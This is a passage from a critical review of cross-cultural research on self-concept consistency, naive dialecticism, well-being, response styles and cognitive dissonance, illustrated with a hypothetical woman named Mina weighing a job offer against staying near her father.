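In the 2008 study, consistency predicted psychological adjustment in all six countries, but most weakly in Japan. The researchers also measured personality coherence, the sense that one's opposite tendencies fit together into a sensible whole. A person can have coherence without behaving the same way everywhere. Mina might feel that arguing with her friends and giving way to her parents both come from caring a great deal about the people around her. Cultural psychologists had proposed that coherence might support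 well-being in East Asians as consistency does in Westerners. Coherence predicted adjustment in all six countries, including Japan. Feeling that one's different sides belong together seems to be good for Americans too, or at least to be associated with well-being.

Church, Alvarez and colleagues (2012), in *Self-concept consistency and short-term stability in eight cultures*, added Venezuela and China and tested 1,384 students in all. The differences between countries again mainly involved Japan. Students' dialecticism accounted for part of these differences, but how independent or interdependent they saw themselves as being did not. Neither did cultural tightness, which is how strong a society's norms are and how strictly people enforce them. The article also summarises a 2010 study by Boucher, which found Chinese students modestly less consistent than Americans and traced the difference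 to dialecticism.

These results make it hard to divide countries into "the West" and everywhere else. In levels of consistency, Japan, perhaps along with its neighbours, seems to differ from all the other countries in the sample. The evidence that consistency matters less for well-being in Japan is less settled, because a later comparison of nine countries found no weaker link there.

### Feeling good and finding life meaningful

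Psychologists distinguish two broad kinds of well-being. Hedonic well-being is feeling good, which they measure by asking about moods, satisfaction with life and often self-esteem. Eudaimonic well-being is finding one's life meaningful and feeling that one is fulfilling one's potential. The two often go together, but a new parent may find life very meaningful while seldom feeling cheerful.

*Relating Self-Concept Consistency to Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-Being in Eight Cultures* (Church, Katigbak and colleagues, 2014) found that in all eight countries, students who were less consistent across roles reported more negative moods and less emotional stability, as did students whose ratings changed more between two sessions a short time apart. The researchers conclude that part of this variability is temperamental and that this part is universal, which is plausible. A student who is easily upset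 will feel calm with an old friend and fragile in front of an examiner, and will rate herself accordingly. She is also likely to have more bad days than her classmates, wherever she lives and whatever people around her believe about contradiction.

The results were different for eudaimonic well-being. It was associated with consistency more reliably in the individualistic countries than in the collectivistic ones, though China only partly fitted the pattern. A woman in Osaka whose personality differs between work and home may be somewhat moodier than her more consistent sister, but she is less likely than an American in her position to feel that her life lacks direction.

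This does not contradict Suh, even though Suh also measured how good people felt, because an association can exist everywhere and still be weaker in some places. Korea was also not one of the eight countries. But if inconsistency is linked to bad moods everywhere, culture may affect how inconsistency feels from day to day less than it affects how people interpret it.

The countries also divide differently on how consistency relates to eudaimonic well-being than on consistency itself. Mexican and Filipino students were about as consistent as Americans in the 2008 study, which is why the researchers looked to dialecticism and not to collectivism. But in the 2014 study, consistency was less reliably tied to a meaningful life in the collectivistic countries as a group. Naive dialecticism explains this poorly, since Mexico is not thought to have much of it. Perhaps these societies instead expect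 people to find meaning in being a good son or a loyal friend, and people can do well in each role without being the same in all of them. The comparison is limited, however, because the only individualistic countries were the United States and Australia, which share a language and a good deal else besides individualism.

The questionnaires may favour the Western ideal as well. The most widely used scale for eudaimonic well-being counts autonomy as one of its six parts, and people score well on autonomy by holding to their own opinions against social pressure. Someone who does that will also be more consistent from role to role. This overlap should inflate the link between consistency and well-being in every country, so it does not by itself explain why the link is weaker in some of them. But the scale may understate the well-being of a daughter who flourishes by adapting to her family.

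### Authenticity and close relationships

In 2011, English and Chen again compared Asian Americans and European Americans, this time measuring how authentic people felt and how good their relationships were. According to Church and colleagues' summary, European Americans whose view of themselves varied more from one relationship to another felt less authentic and had poorer relationships, but Asian Americans showed no such association. In both groups, people whose view of themselves within a single relationship shifted over time felt less authentic and reported poorer relationships.

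If Mina is like the Asian Americans in the study, we can infer little about whether she feels like herself from her being meek with her father every Sunday and argumentative with her friends every Friday. Being meek with her father one Sunday and furious with him the next would be a bad sign in either group. Relationships everywhere may need people to be somewhat predictable towards each other.

All the participants lived in the United States, so the two groups shared a language and, for the most part, schools and laws. That makes translation or national wealth a less likely cause of the difference. It also makes the study better evidence about growing up in an Asian American family than about living in Asia.

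The link between a consistent identity and well-being also varies among Americans. Cross, Gore and Morris (2003), in *The Relational-Interdependent Self-Construal, Self-Concept Consistency, and Well-Being*, measured how far people define themselves through their close relationships, and found that consistency was less closely tied to well-being among those who did so strongly. In this respect, an American who thinks of herself first as a sister and a wife may have more in common with Suh's Korean students than with her more independent neighbours.

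### Changing over the years

So far the research has mostly compared roles, or sessions a few weeks apart, nearly always among students. In *Culture Is Associated With the Experience of Long-Term Self-Concept Changes* (2020), Haas and vanDellen looked at adults who came to see themselves differently over several years. They used two large surveys, one of people in the Tokyo area and one of Americans. Participants rated themselves on 30 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "self-confident," and did so again later. The analysis included 630 Japanese participants, whose average age at the start was 54, and 3,731 Americans, whose average age was 47.

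For each person, Haas and vanDellen averaged how far the 30 ratings had moved in either direction. They then asked whether people who had changed more were doing worse at the second survey than their well-being at the first predicted. In the United States, these people were doing worse than predicted in mood, life satisfaction, eudaimonic well-being and closeness to family. In Japan, people who had changed more did not tend to be worse off. The gap between the countries was widest for eudaimonic well-being, which is consistent with the eight-country study.

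Americans with an unstable sense of self reported less support and more strain in their families. The result is a little surprising, because one might have expected such instability to cause the most trouble at home in Japan, where so much depends on fitting in with the people closest to you.

The Japanese surveys were about four years apart and the American ones about nine, so Haas and vanDellen multiplied the Americans' change scores by 4/9, assuming that people change at a steady rate. This lowered the average American change from 0.46 points to 0.20, compared with 0.48 in Japan. The adjustment therefore accounts for almost all of the article's finding that the Japanese changed much more. The assumption is doubtful for scores of this kind because some of the change between any two questionnaires is noise, which does not build up over the years. A man who ticks 3 for "talkative" in one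 survey and 4 in the next may be exactly as talkative as before.

The adjustment may also have exaggerated the difference in well-being. It shrank the Americans' changes in self-concept but not their changes in well-being, so each point of change in self-concept appears to matter more for their well-being. Standardising the scores within each country would have cancelled this out. The researchers appear to have standardised across both countries together, judging by the published estimates. The American estimates are no more precise than the Japanese ones, even though they come from six times as many people.

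If so, the American slopes are 9/4 times too steep for a fair comparison. In the analysis of whether people came to describe themselves more or less favourably, the published slope for life satisfaction is 2.4 times as steep in the United States as in Japan, but without the adjustment the two would be about the same. For eudaimonic well-being, the published slope is five times as steep and would still be more than twice as steep without the adjustment. So the cultural difference looks fairly robust for eudaimonic well-being but not for life satisfaction. Haas and vanDellen also urge caution, but because the adjectives did not measure personality in quite the same way in the two countries.

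The Americans who fared worst had come to see themselves less favourably, particularly as less assertive or less conscientious. Haas and vanDellen take this as a sign that American culture discourages people from changing. It could equally be that becoming less conscientious harms a person's career, as they acknowledge, or that people think less of themselves after a bad few years. As with Locke's students, how people describe themselves may matter more than whether those descriptions stay the same.

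### How much weaker, and for whom?

A weaker link between consistency and well-being in East Asia usually means a smaller positive association. It does not mean that inconsistent people are better off there, or that consistency does harm. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 in one country and 0.2 in another. About 63% of the people who are more consistent than average will also be happier than average in the first country, and about 56% in the second. If consistency and well-being were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. Both countries would have many contented people who vary a great deal from role to role, which is enough to refute the strong claim that nobody can be well without a consistent identity.

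Nearly all of this evidence comes from students describing themselves on questionnaires, so the association between inconsistency and unhappiness could have several explanations. Inconsistency might make people unhappy, as Lecky and Jourard thought, but unhappiness might also make people inconsistent, or a volatile temperament might cause both. A single bad role could also cause both. In all eight countries of the 2012 study, students' traits varied partly according to how well each role met their needs for autonomy, competence and closeness to others. A student who is lively with friends but silent with a bullying supervisor will score low on consistency and will probably be unhappy, and changing supervisors would remedy this.

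None of these studies tested whether making people more consistent makes them happier. The closest to an experiment is the 2004 study that primed people with dialectical ideas, but it concerned beliefs about contradiction, not behaviour in different roles. So even if Mina's low score makes it somewhat more likely that she is unhappy, more so in Cleveland than in Seoul, these studies give her no particular reason to start arguing with her father.

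## Could norms, self-criticism or answering habits explain the differences?

Norms, self-criticism and answering habits could explain much of the difference in consistency across roles, but rather less of the difference in how contradictory people say they are. Cultural psychologists usually attribute low consistency in Japan to social expectations to behave differently in different company, or to people seeing nothing odd in contradicting themselves. But modest people and people who favour the middle of a rating scale also tend to get low consistency scores, whatever they think about contradiction.

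### What other people approve of

The differences that need explaining are mostly in Japan and Korea. Locke, Church and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-Situational Self-Consistency in Nine Cultures*, count seven earlier studies that compared consistency in Western countries with consistency in China or Southeast Asia. Four found no difference, two found less consistency in the Asian country, and one found more in China. All three studies that included Japan or Korea found less consistency there.

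Mina defers to her parents, but we can't tell from her ratings whether she is deferential by nature or does it because they like it. An injunctive norm is a belief about which behaviour other people approve of in a given situation. To measure these norms alongside behaviour, Locke and colleagues first asked 1,882 students in nine countries how often they showed each of 20 traits in four situations: at home with parents, at home with siblings, at college with friends and at college with professors. For each of these 80 combinations, the students then judged how often the other people there would think it appropriate for them to show the trait. Ten of the traits were plainly good or bad, such as patient and bossy, and the other ten were fairly neutral, such as quiet and outspoken.

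Norms make a person's behaviour vary between situations only where the norms themselves differ. A student doing algebra alone may pace around the room, swear at the book or give up. With her friends or her professor she will probably sit still and work, because both expect it. Here the norms make her more consistent. The familiar accounts of Japan therefore depend on one of two things being true. If Confucian tradition gives each relationship its own rules, approved behaviour should vary more from one situation to another in Japan. If the Japanese are especially responsive to what others expect, their behaviour should follow approval more closely.

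The table gives the estimates for each country.

| Country | Behaviour across situations | Approved behaviour across situations | How closely behaviour follows approval | Behaviour across situations, approval held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Canada | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Australia | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Japan | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
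| Malaysia | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Philippines | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Ecuador | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Mexico | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Venezuela | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The figures are slopes for ratings on a seven-point scale. The 0.44 for the United States means that an American student who rated one trait a point higher than another in one situation rated it, on average, 0.44 points higher in a different situation. The last column shows how much of that difference remains when people in the second situation approve of both traits equally.

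Neither account of Japan fits the results. Japanese students, like American students, thought that their parents, siblings, friends and professors wanted much the same things from them. Their behaviour also followed approval less closely than that of any other group. Once the researchers held approval constant, the gap in consistency between Japan and the United States disappeared. Approval accounts for about 0.25 of the American slope but only about 0.09 of the Japanese one (the first column minus the last).

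Locke and colleagues also subtracted each country's average rating for each trait in each situation, which leaves only how a student differs from her compatriots, something close to what her friends would call her personality. With approval again held constant, the slope was 0.28 in both the United States and Japan, so the Japanese students' dispositions were as steady as the Americans'. The researchers regard this as the critical comparison because naive dialecticism and the theory that East Asians define themselves through their relationships both seem to predict weaker personal dispositions in Japan.

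Approval doesn't fully explain the differences, since students in the three Latin American countries remained much more consistent than the rest. Locke and colleagues had not predicted this, and earlier studies had not found it, so it may not replicate. But it does fit Latin American samples' low scores on the Dialectical Self Scale.

The link between consistency and well-being was also weaker in this analysis. A student one standard deviation above average in self-esteem had a consistency slope 0.083 higher than the average student's, but only 0.027 higher with approval held constant. For recent mood, the difference fell from 0.077 to 0.018. Most of the apparent benefit of consistency went with believing that one behaves as other people would like. The remainder was small, though statistically reliable. This is fairly good news for Mina. If her father likes deference and her friends enjoy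 an argument, she is inconsistent, but she behaves as each of them would like.

Locke and colleagues did not find a significantly weaker link between consistency and well-being in Japan, although Church and colleagues had found one in 2008. Only Malaysia differed significantly, with a stronger link between consistency and self-esteem. Its slope was 0.070 higher, but that estimate was imprecise (99% interval 0.002 to 0.138). If the Japanese estimate was about as imprecise, the link there could have been half as strong as elsewhere without the study detecting the difference. The study also measured only hedonic well-being, and the evidence for a cultural difference was always better for meaning in life.

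### Modest answers

Japanese students describe themselves as behaving in less approved ways, which may be because they do behave that way or because they describe the same behaviour less favourably. A study of self-reports cannot separate these two explanations, but Locke and colleagues note that Japanese people tend to flatter themselves less than others do.

Modesty can lower a consistency score just because of how the score is calculated. The table shows two invented students whose friends and parents all want the same things from them.

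| Trait | What everyone approves of | Ivo, friends | Ivo, parents | Ruth, friends | Ruth, parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Patient | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Bossy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moody | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Ivo and Ruth each move by exactly one point on every trait, but the correlation between Ivo's two columns is 0.92 and Ruth's is 0. Ivo rates his good and bad qualities so far apart that a one-point shift hardly disturbs the pattern, while Ruth rates hers so close together that the same shift removes it. Ruth's ratings also follow approval much less closely, with slopes of about 0.2 where Ivo's are close to 1. Her modest opinion of herself is enough to produce both differences that set the Japanese students apart.

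A measure of spread across roles would treat Ivo and Ruth alike. It has the opposite weakness, because ratings near the ends of the scale have less room to vary, which can make someone look steady.

In the 2006 study of American students, Locke found that the usual consistency index correlated at 0.82 with denying the same bad traits in every situation, and at −0.37 with admitting to the same ones. Students who admitted to the same faults everywhere therefore tended to score as less consistent. Locke suggested that this could explain Suh's results. If Americans describe themselves more favourably than Koreans, and benefit more from doing so, they will have higher consistency scores and a stronger link between those scores and well-being, even if people in both countries value consistency equally. Counting claimed virtues and admitted faults separately could test this. On Locke's account,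 Koreans might be more consistent than Americans about their faults.

Gage, Coker and Jobson ran a similar study in Britain in 2015. According to Locke and colleagues, East Asian participants who had lived there for less than five years were less likely than British natives to claim the same good traits in every situation, but more likely to admit to the same bad ones. If the newcomers were generally indifferent to consistency, both kinds of repetition should have been less common among them. But some of this pattern would appear by chance if they admitted to more faults. Someone who ticks 50% of the bad traits at random in each of two situations will tick 25% of them twice, on average, while someone who ticks 30% will tick only 9% twice. The result is better evidence that the groups differ in modesty than that either group is more consistent.

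Researchers who favour dialecticism can reasonably reply that Ruth may not be modest. She may really think she is about as moody as she is patient. Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues found this kind of mixed self-evaluation among Chinese students and attributed it to dialectical thinking. Locke and colleagues assume that dialecticism would not change the match between behaviour and approval, but a defender can reject that assumption. If seeing both good and bad in oneself is part of a dialectical self, then holding approval constant removes some of what the theory was meant to explain. But this reply describes a student whose mixed opinion of herself stays fairly steady in all company, which is some way from the fluid self, changing with each relationship, that cultural psychologists have often described.

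Defenders can also cite the 2009 finding that East Asians' implicit self-beliefs were more inconsistent, since it is harder to be modest on an implicit task than on a questionnaire.

### A preference for the middle

The inconsistency score for opposite traits has a related problem, since marking the midpoint for both traits scores 0.90 and East Asian samples choose the midpoint more often. Hamamura, Heine and Paulhus (2008), in *Cultural Differences in Response Styles*, pooled answers to a ten-item self-esteem questionnaire from 4,835 people. Students in Japan chose the midpoint 2.7 times on average, North Americans of East Asian descent 2.0 times and North Americans of European descent 1.2 times. Suppose people also chose the midpoint at these rates when rating opposite traits, always for both traits in a pair, and marked every other pair 2 and 6, which scores 0.50. The average inconsistency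 score would then be about 0.61 in Japan and 0.55 among North Americans of European descent, although nobody in either group had affirmed two opposites.

The same data also showed why self-esteem questionnaires are poorly suited to detecting answering habits. People with high self-esteem have to agree strongly with favourable statements and disagree strongly with unfavourable ones, so they can't answer moderately. A low score can come from a low opinion of oneself or from a habit of choosing the middle.

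Hamamura and colleagues therefore compared how 158 students at a Canadian university, 86 of whom spoke an East Asian language at home and 72 a European one, rated themselves on 75 personality adjectives. The researchers dropped the 49 adjectives on which the groups' average ratings differed, so a general tendency to modesty is unlikely to explain any differences on the remaining 26. On those, the East Asian group still chose the midpoint somewhat more often, 4.9 times against 3.9, and still gave more similar answers to opposite adjectives. The difference in answers to opposite adjectives was about a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The corresponding groups had differed by half a standard deviation on the self-esteem questionnaire.

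Dialecticism may cause these habits. A person who thinks of her timid moments whenever she reads "bold" has a good reason to mark the midpoint. In the Canadian sample, students with higher scores on the Dialectical Self Scale gave more similar answers to opposites (a correlation of 0.29, or 0.21 after the researchers controlled for how often people chose the midpoint). Once the researchers accounted for dialecticism, the two groups no longer differed significantly in either habit. If Hamamura and colleagues are right, correcting cross-cultural data for answering habits will also remove some real differences.

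The researchers argue that the influence could not run the other way, from a preference for the midpoint to a high score on the Dialectical Self Scale, because both groups' averages were already close to 4, the middle of that scale. This argument is sound for the Canadian students, whose averages were 4.11 and 3.87, but weaker for wider gaps. In the 19-sample survey by Zell and colleagues, the American average was 3.54 and the Chinese average 4.11. A strong enough preference for the midpoint could raise the average of a group that really resembled the Americans to 4, most of the way to the Chinese average. Raising it past 4 would require something else, such as real dialecticism or a general habit of agreeing with statements.

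Zell and colleagues found that dialecticism was still related to attitudes to action and inaction after they controlled for response style. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show how large the differences between countries would be without answering habits.

Comparing countries on any questionnaire also requires the statements to work the same way everywhere. How strict this requirement is depends on what is being compared. For correlations, it is roughly enough that each statement is equally closely tied to the underlying attitude in every country. Locke and colleagues tested this for their measures of self-esteem and mood, and both passed. Comparing averages also requires people with the same attitude to give the same answer to each statement, wherever they live. If "I sometimes believe two things that contradict each other" sounded like an admission of confusion in Spanish and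 like a truism in Korean, Colombians would score lower than equally dialectical Koreans, even if the statement were just as closely tied to dialecticism in both languages.

Zell and colleagues found that the Dialectical Self Scale had a similar structure in 19 samples. This is mainly evidence of the weaker kind, but ranking countries requires the stronger kind. Setionago reports that the 2026 meta-analysis warns against treating its scores as a definitive ranking. This problem affects comparisons within one country less. The Canadian students studied at the same university, and those from East Asian homes still scored almost half a standard deviation higher on the scale.

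### The experiments behind the theory

Naive dialecticism is supposed to be a way of thinking about everything, including the self. If it is real, it should also show up when people read proverbs, settle quarrels and weigh evidence. Peng and Nisbett looked for it there in their five studies.

Peng and Nisbett began with books of proverbs. About 12% of the proverbs in a Chinese collection contained a contradiction, such as "too humble is half proud", compared with fewer than 3% in an American one. Chinese students at the University of Michigan preferred the contradictory Chinese proverbs to the plain ones, while American students preferred the plain American proverbs. Familiarity could explain this, so Peng and Nisbett repeated the study with Yiddish proverbs, which should have been new to both groups. The Chinese again liked the contradictory proverbs more than the Americans did, and the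 groups did not differ on the others. However, people may like a proverb for its wit or rhythm, and liking a contradictory proverb is weak evidence of tolerating contradiction in an argument.

Next, participants wrote about two everyday conflicts. When the conflict was between mothers and daughters with different values, 72% of the Chinese responses and 26% of the American ones saw fault on both sides and looked for a compromise. When it was between going to school and having fun, about half of the Chinese responses and 12% of the American ones did so. These differences are large, but a person can seek a compromise because she dislikes conflict. Someone who advises Mina and her father to compromise is trying to end the contradiction between them rather than tolerating it.

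In the fourth study, participants chose between two arguments for the same conclusion. One pair was about Aristotle's claim that heavier objects fall faster. The logical argument was Galileo's: if a heavy object sits on top of a light one, Aristotle's rule implies both that the pair falls faster than the heavy object alone and that the light one slows it down. The dialectical argument was that Aristotle had ignored the surroundings, such as wind and height. A second pair was about the existence of God. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant always preferring the dialectical argument, the Chinese averaged 2.22 and the Americans 1.56. The Chinese were thus close to evenly split, and the dialectical arguments were about context more than contradiction.

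The studies of Yiddish proverbs, conflicts and arguments all used the same 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students, so their results are less independent than they would be with separate samples. Peng and Nisbett point out that the Chinese students had lived in the United States for several years, which probably made the differences smaller.

The fifth study was larger and tested the theory most directly. Undergraduates in Michigan (102) and Beijing (136) rated how far they believed short reports of research on five topics, including whether smokers tend to be thin. Some saw only one of two conflicting findings on each topic, and others saw both. Americans who saw both believed the more plausible finding more strongly than Americans who saw it alone. Chinese students who saw both believed the more plausible finding less and the less plausible one more. Neither reaction makes much sense,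 because evidence against a claim is no reason to believe it more firmly, and support for a more plausible claim doesn't make an unlikely one more likely. A general preference for the middle of the scale would not easily explain the Chinese result, because it should also have affected the students who saw only one finding.

Later researchers have had trouble finding the same difference. In *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Van der Henst, Mercier and colleagues (2006) tested Japanese and French participants who encountered a view that conflicted with their own. The researchers expected people everywhere to guard against being misled, and so to give more weight to their own belief than to someone else's. Both groups did, apparently in the same way. The test was somewhat different from Peng and Nisbett's, in which students read two reports and had no position of their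 own to defend. People might compromise between two strangers' views but still keep to their own view when someone disagrees with them.

*Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (Mercier, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presents a challenge that is harder to dismiss. The researchers tested alternative interpretations of two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and added a new experiment. Overall, their Chinese and French participants behaved alike, without the differences Peng and Nisbett had reported. Mercier had already reviewed the wider set of experiments on Eastern and Western reasoning in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning* (2011) and found no difference in kind. On this view, people in both places can think holistically or analytically when the context calls for it.

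Spencer-Rodgers, Williams and Peng, who support the theory, write in *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010) that a decade of research had replicated and extended the core finding. They describe that finding broadly, as a difference in how far people see the world as contradictory and changing. Questionnaires and predictions about the future can show that difference even if Chinese students don't believe both of two conflicting reports. The review also came out five years before the failed experiments with Chinese and French participants.

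Researchers on both sides have a stake in the result. Mercier, who took part in both sets of experiments that found no difference, defends a theory that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, which implies that its basic skills should be universal. Peng helped propose naive dialecticism and co-wrote the 2010 review and the 2026 meta-analysis. The Western participants were American in the original studies and French in the studies that found no difference, so Americans may be the unusual group. The original result would then hold for Americans but not for Westerners in general.

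The differences in self-description could hold up even if every one of the 1999 experiments failed to replicate, because more than 23,000 people's answers to the Dialectical Self Scale do not depend on 66 graduate students' preferences among proverbs. Those failures would, however, weaken the explanation that a general tolerance of contradiction produces the differences. For example, a student in Osaka may agree that she is changeable and full of contradictions and still think that a classmate who disagrees with her is wrong.

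## Does accepting contradictory traits mean accepting conflicting wishes?

Accepting contradictory traits probably doesn't lead in any simple way to accepting conflicting wishes. Someone who is relaxed about having opposite traits may still be miserable about having to give up one wish for another. Mina can believe that she is both bold and timid without having to do anything about it, but the job offer has a deadline, and she must either leave her father without her company or let the firm hire someone else.

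Wholeheartedness is about the will, but most cross-cultural research on the self is about how people describe themselves. Some studies are more relevant to what people want. They compare how people in different cultures live with their choices, mixed feelings and divided opinions, how much they mind falling short of their ideals, and whether they do better when they pursue goals they regard as their own.

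### Living with a choice

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding thoughts that do not fit together. Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory in 1957, predicted that people would try to get rid of this discomfort. Researchers often test this by looking at what happens after a difficult choice. If Mina takes the job, everything she likes about home becomes a reason to think she chose badly. To feel better, she might decide that the job is even better than she thought and that her home town was always dull.

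Heine and Lehman (1997), in *Culture, Dissonance, and Self-Affirmation*, ran this test with music. They asked 66 Canadians and 64 young Japanese visitors to Vancouver to pick the ten albums they would most like to own from a list of 40. Each person marked on a 118-millimetre line how much they would like each album, then ranked the ten. The experimenter then offered each person a choice between two albums from the middle of their ranking, usually the fifth and sixth. A few minutes later, everyone rated all ten again.

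The Canadians now rated the album they had chosen higher relative to the one they had turned down, especially if they had just received an invented, unflattering personality profile. The Japanese participants did not, even after an unflattering profile that made them feel at least as bad as the Canadians felt. Their ratings changed by about as much as the Canadians' did, but not in favour of their choice, so a habit of marking the middle of the line is an unlikely explanation.

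Heine and Lehman explain their result mainly by how people define themselves, rather than by how well they tolerate contradiction. They argue that North Americans define themselves largely by inner qualities such as taste and judgement, so a possible bad choice threatens their view of themselves. In their account, Japanese people define themselves more by their roles and relationships, which choosing the wrong album doesn't threaten. If so, Japanese people would be expected to justify their choices when other people are involved.

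In two later sets of experiments, Japanese and Asian Canadian participants justified their choices more when other people were involved. *Is There Any “Free” Choice?* (Kitayama and colleagues, 2004) found that Japanese participants justified their choices only when the researchers had brought other people to mind, with either a questionnaire or schematic faces. European Americans justified theirs either way. In *On the Cultural Guises of Cognitive Dissonance* (Hoshino-Browne and colleagues, 2005), participants chose for themselves or for a friend. European Canadians justified their choices more when choosing for themselves, while Asian Canadians and Japanese did so more when choosing for a friend.

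People from both backgrounds adjusted their preferences to fit their choices, but they differed in which choices led them to do so. For East Asian participants, it mattered whom they were choosing for, which it should not have if they simply found contradiction normal. Mina's decision about the job, made with her father watching, is the kind of choice that should lead people in Seoul to adjust their preferences.

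### Do the dissonance effects hold up?

All three sets of experiments used a method with a flaw that psychologists recognised only later. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that ratings can spread apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences have changed.

Suppose a participant's real liking for album A is 70 millimetres and for album B is 60, but she first marks them at 64 and 66. The albums look tied, so the experimenter offers her those two. She takes A because she likes it more, and her second marks are accurate, at 70 and 60. A has gone up by 6 and B has gone down by 6, so the researcher records 12 millimetres of justification, although her feelings about the albums haven't changed. Errors can also exaggerate a real preference, but the experimenter picks albums that look tied, so pairs whose errors hide a preference turn up more often.

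*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that had corrected for this, with 2,191 participants. Choosing still changed people's preferences, by 0.40 standard deviations on average. So the effect is real, but the older studies mixed it with the false one.

This also affects the comparison between cultures, because the false effect appears only if people choose what they privately like more. If the Japanese participants sometimes chose on other grounds, such as which album a flatmate would enjoy, they would show less of it. The two groups could then differ even if nobody in either had justified their choice. Heine and Lehman did check how often people took the album they had first rated higher, and the rates were similar (59% for the Japanese and 52% for the Canadians). But this is a weak check, because when two albums seem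 about equally good, the first rating predicts the choice little better than chance in either group.

In another standard method, which has been less successful, students write arguments for a policy they oppose. Those who feel free to refuse are expected to become more favorable to the policy than those who follow instructions. Heine and Lehman found several Japanese experiments and one with Chinese refugees in Hong Kong that had failed to produce this effect, and only one Japanese experiment that had produced it. They took the failures as a sign that dissonance is partly cultural.

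Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, then tried the method with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the unpopular policy. The table shows the average ratings afterwards. Participants rated the two feelings from 1 to 5.

| What students wrote | Support for the policy | Felt uncomfortable | Felt conflicted |
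|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for it, after a reminder that they could refuse | 2.60 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Arguments for it, on instruction | 2.66 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Suggestions on other topics, after the same reminder | 2.14 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Being free to refuse made no difference to students' support for the policy. The early failures to find the effect in Japan may not be due to anything specific to Japan, since the effect did not appear in the worldwide sample either.

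Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted, and they ended up slightly more favourable to the policy than students who wrote about something else. But among those who were free to refuse the task, the more conflicted students were less favourable, which is not what we would expect if people change their minds to relieve discomfort. Students who argued against their own view may just have found some of their arguments persuasive.

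The results did not differ significantly between laboratories. However, the three in Japan and South Korea had fewer than 200 eligible students in total, too few to show a modest cultural difference. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to test, with the same data, whether the effects are stronger in more individualistic countries.

Even if the original cultural difference is real, it has less to do with wholeheartedness than it may seem. Wholeheartedness allows contrary desires to remain, so a Japanese participant who still likes the album she turned down may still be wholehearted about her choice. A Canadian who talks himself out of wanting the other album has done more than wholeheartedness requires. None of these experiments measured whether people stood behind their choices.

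### Mixed feelings

Schimmack, Oishi and Diener (2002) looked at how often people in 38 nations reported pleasant and unpleasant emotions. In most places, people who often felt good tended to feel bad less often, but this relationship was weaker in Asian countries with dialectical traditions. As with the Dialectical Self Scale, individualism did not explain the difference. Other psychologists have cited the result as evidence that East Asians have more mixed emotions.

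But a person who is often happy and often sad need not be both at once. Mina might be delighted about the job on Monday and wretched about her father on Tuesday, and report plenty of both emotions for the week. Scollon and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cultural groups, including Japanese, Indian and European American students, to report their feelings at many separate moments. In some of the Asian groups, people who felt more pleasant emotion overall also felt more unpleasant emotion. But from moment to moment, people in every group tended to feel less unpleasant emotion when they felt more pleasant emotion. The differences between nations may therefore mean only that some people have, or report, more emotion of every kind.

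Feeling two ways at once is also different from wanting two incompatible things. Mina could cry at the station and still have no doubt that she wants to be on the train.

### Mixed opinions

An opinion is closer to a wish than a trait rating is, because people who think well of something usually want more of it. In *Culture Moderates the Pliability of Ambivalent Attitudes*, Ng, Hynie and MacDonald (2012) studied students' opinions of silk and of dormitories. Students rated the good and bad sides of each separately, from 1 to 4, and the researchers scored ambivalence as the average of the two ratings minus the difference between them. A student who rated both sides of dormitories 4 would get an ambivalence score of 4, and one who rated both sides 1 would get a score of 1. Unlike the inconsistency score for opposite traits, this measure distinguishes people who are torn from those who are indifferent.

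The students then read an essay for or against each subject. The more ambivalent European Canadians were, the further they moved towards the essay's position, as earlier Western studies had found, but ambivalence made no detectable difference among East Asian Canadians. Ng and colleagues suggest that East Asians feel less need to resolve a mixed opinion, so they are no more likely to change it than any other opinion.

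The study did not measure how the students felt about being ambivalent. It included the Dialectical Self Scale, but the scores were unrelated to the students' opinions or ambivalence. So there is a cultural difference in how ambivalent opinions change, but little evidence that naive dialecticism causes it.

Pang, Keh and colleagues (2017), in *Every coin has two sides*, did measure discomfort. In their first study, 117 American students read pairs of research findings that seemed to conflict. Half explained why both findings could be right, and the other half chose the more plausible one. All the students then read six reviews of a Miami hotel, either all favourable or evenly split, imagined booking a room there, and rated how agitated, tense and anxious they felt.

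The students who had practised seeing both sides felt less discomfort than the others when the reviews were split, but more when the reviews were uniformly favourable. The researchers proposed that people who expect everything to have two sides suspect they are missing something when they hear only one, and tested this explanation in a second study. If this extended from hotels to people, someone who thinks dialectically might be uneasy about a wish with nothing to be said against it, and so perhaps about a wholehearted Mina.

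All four of the article's studies primed people to think in an Eastern or Western way, although it describes the results as differences between Eastern and Western consumers. The first study compared two groups of Americans and had no unprimed group. Explaining both findings may have made one group calmer about mixed evidence, but having to choose between the findings may equally have made the other group less comfortable with it.

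The researchers also checked that the prime worked in both countries. After practising picking a side, Chinese students preferred a logical argument to a dialectical one by 0.67 points, and American students by 0.76. There were only about 17 students in each condition, so the similarity may be due to chance. But if a few minutes' practice can have this effect, people may be able to adopt either way of thinking when the situation calls for it.

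### When a decision is due

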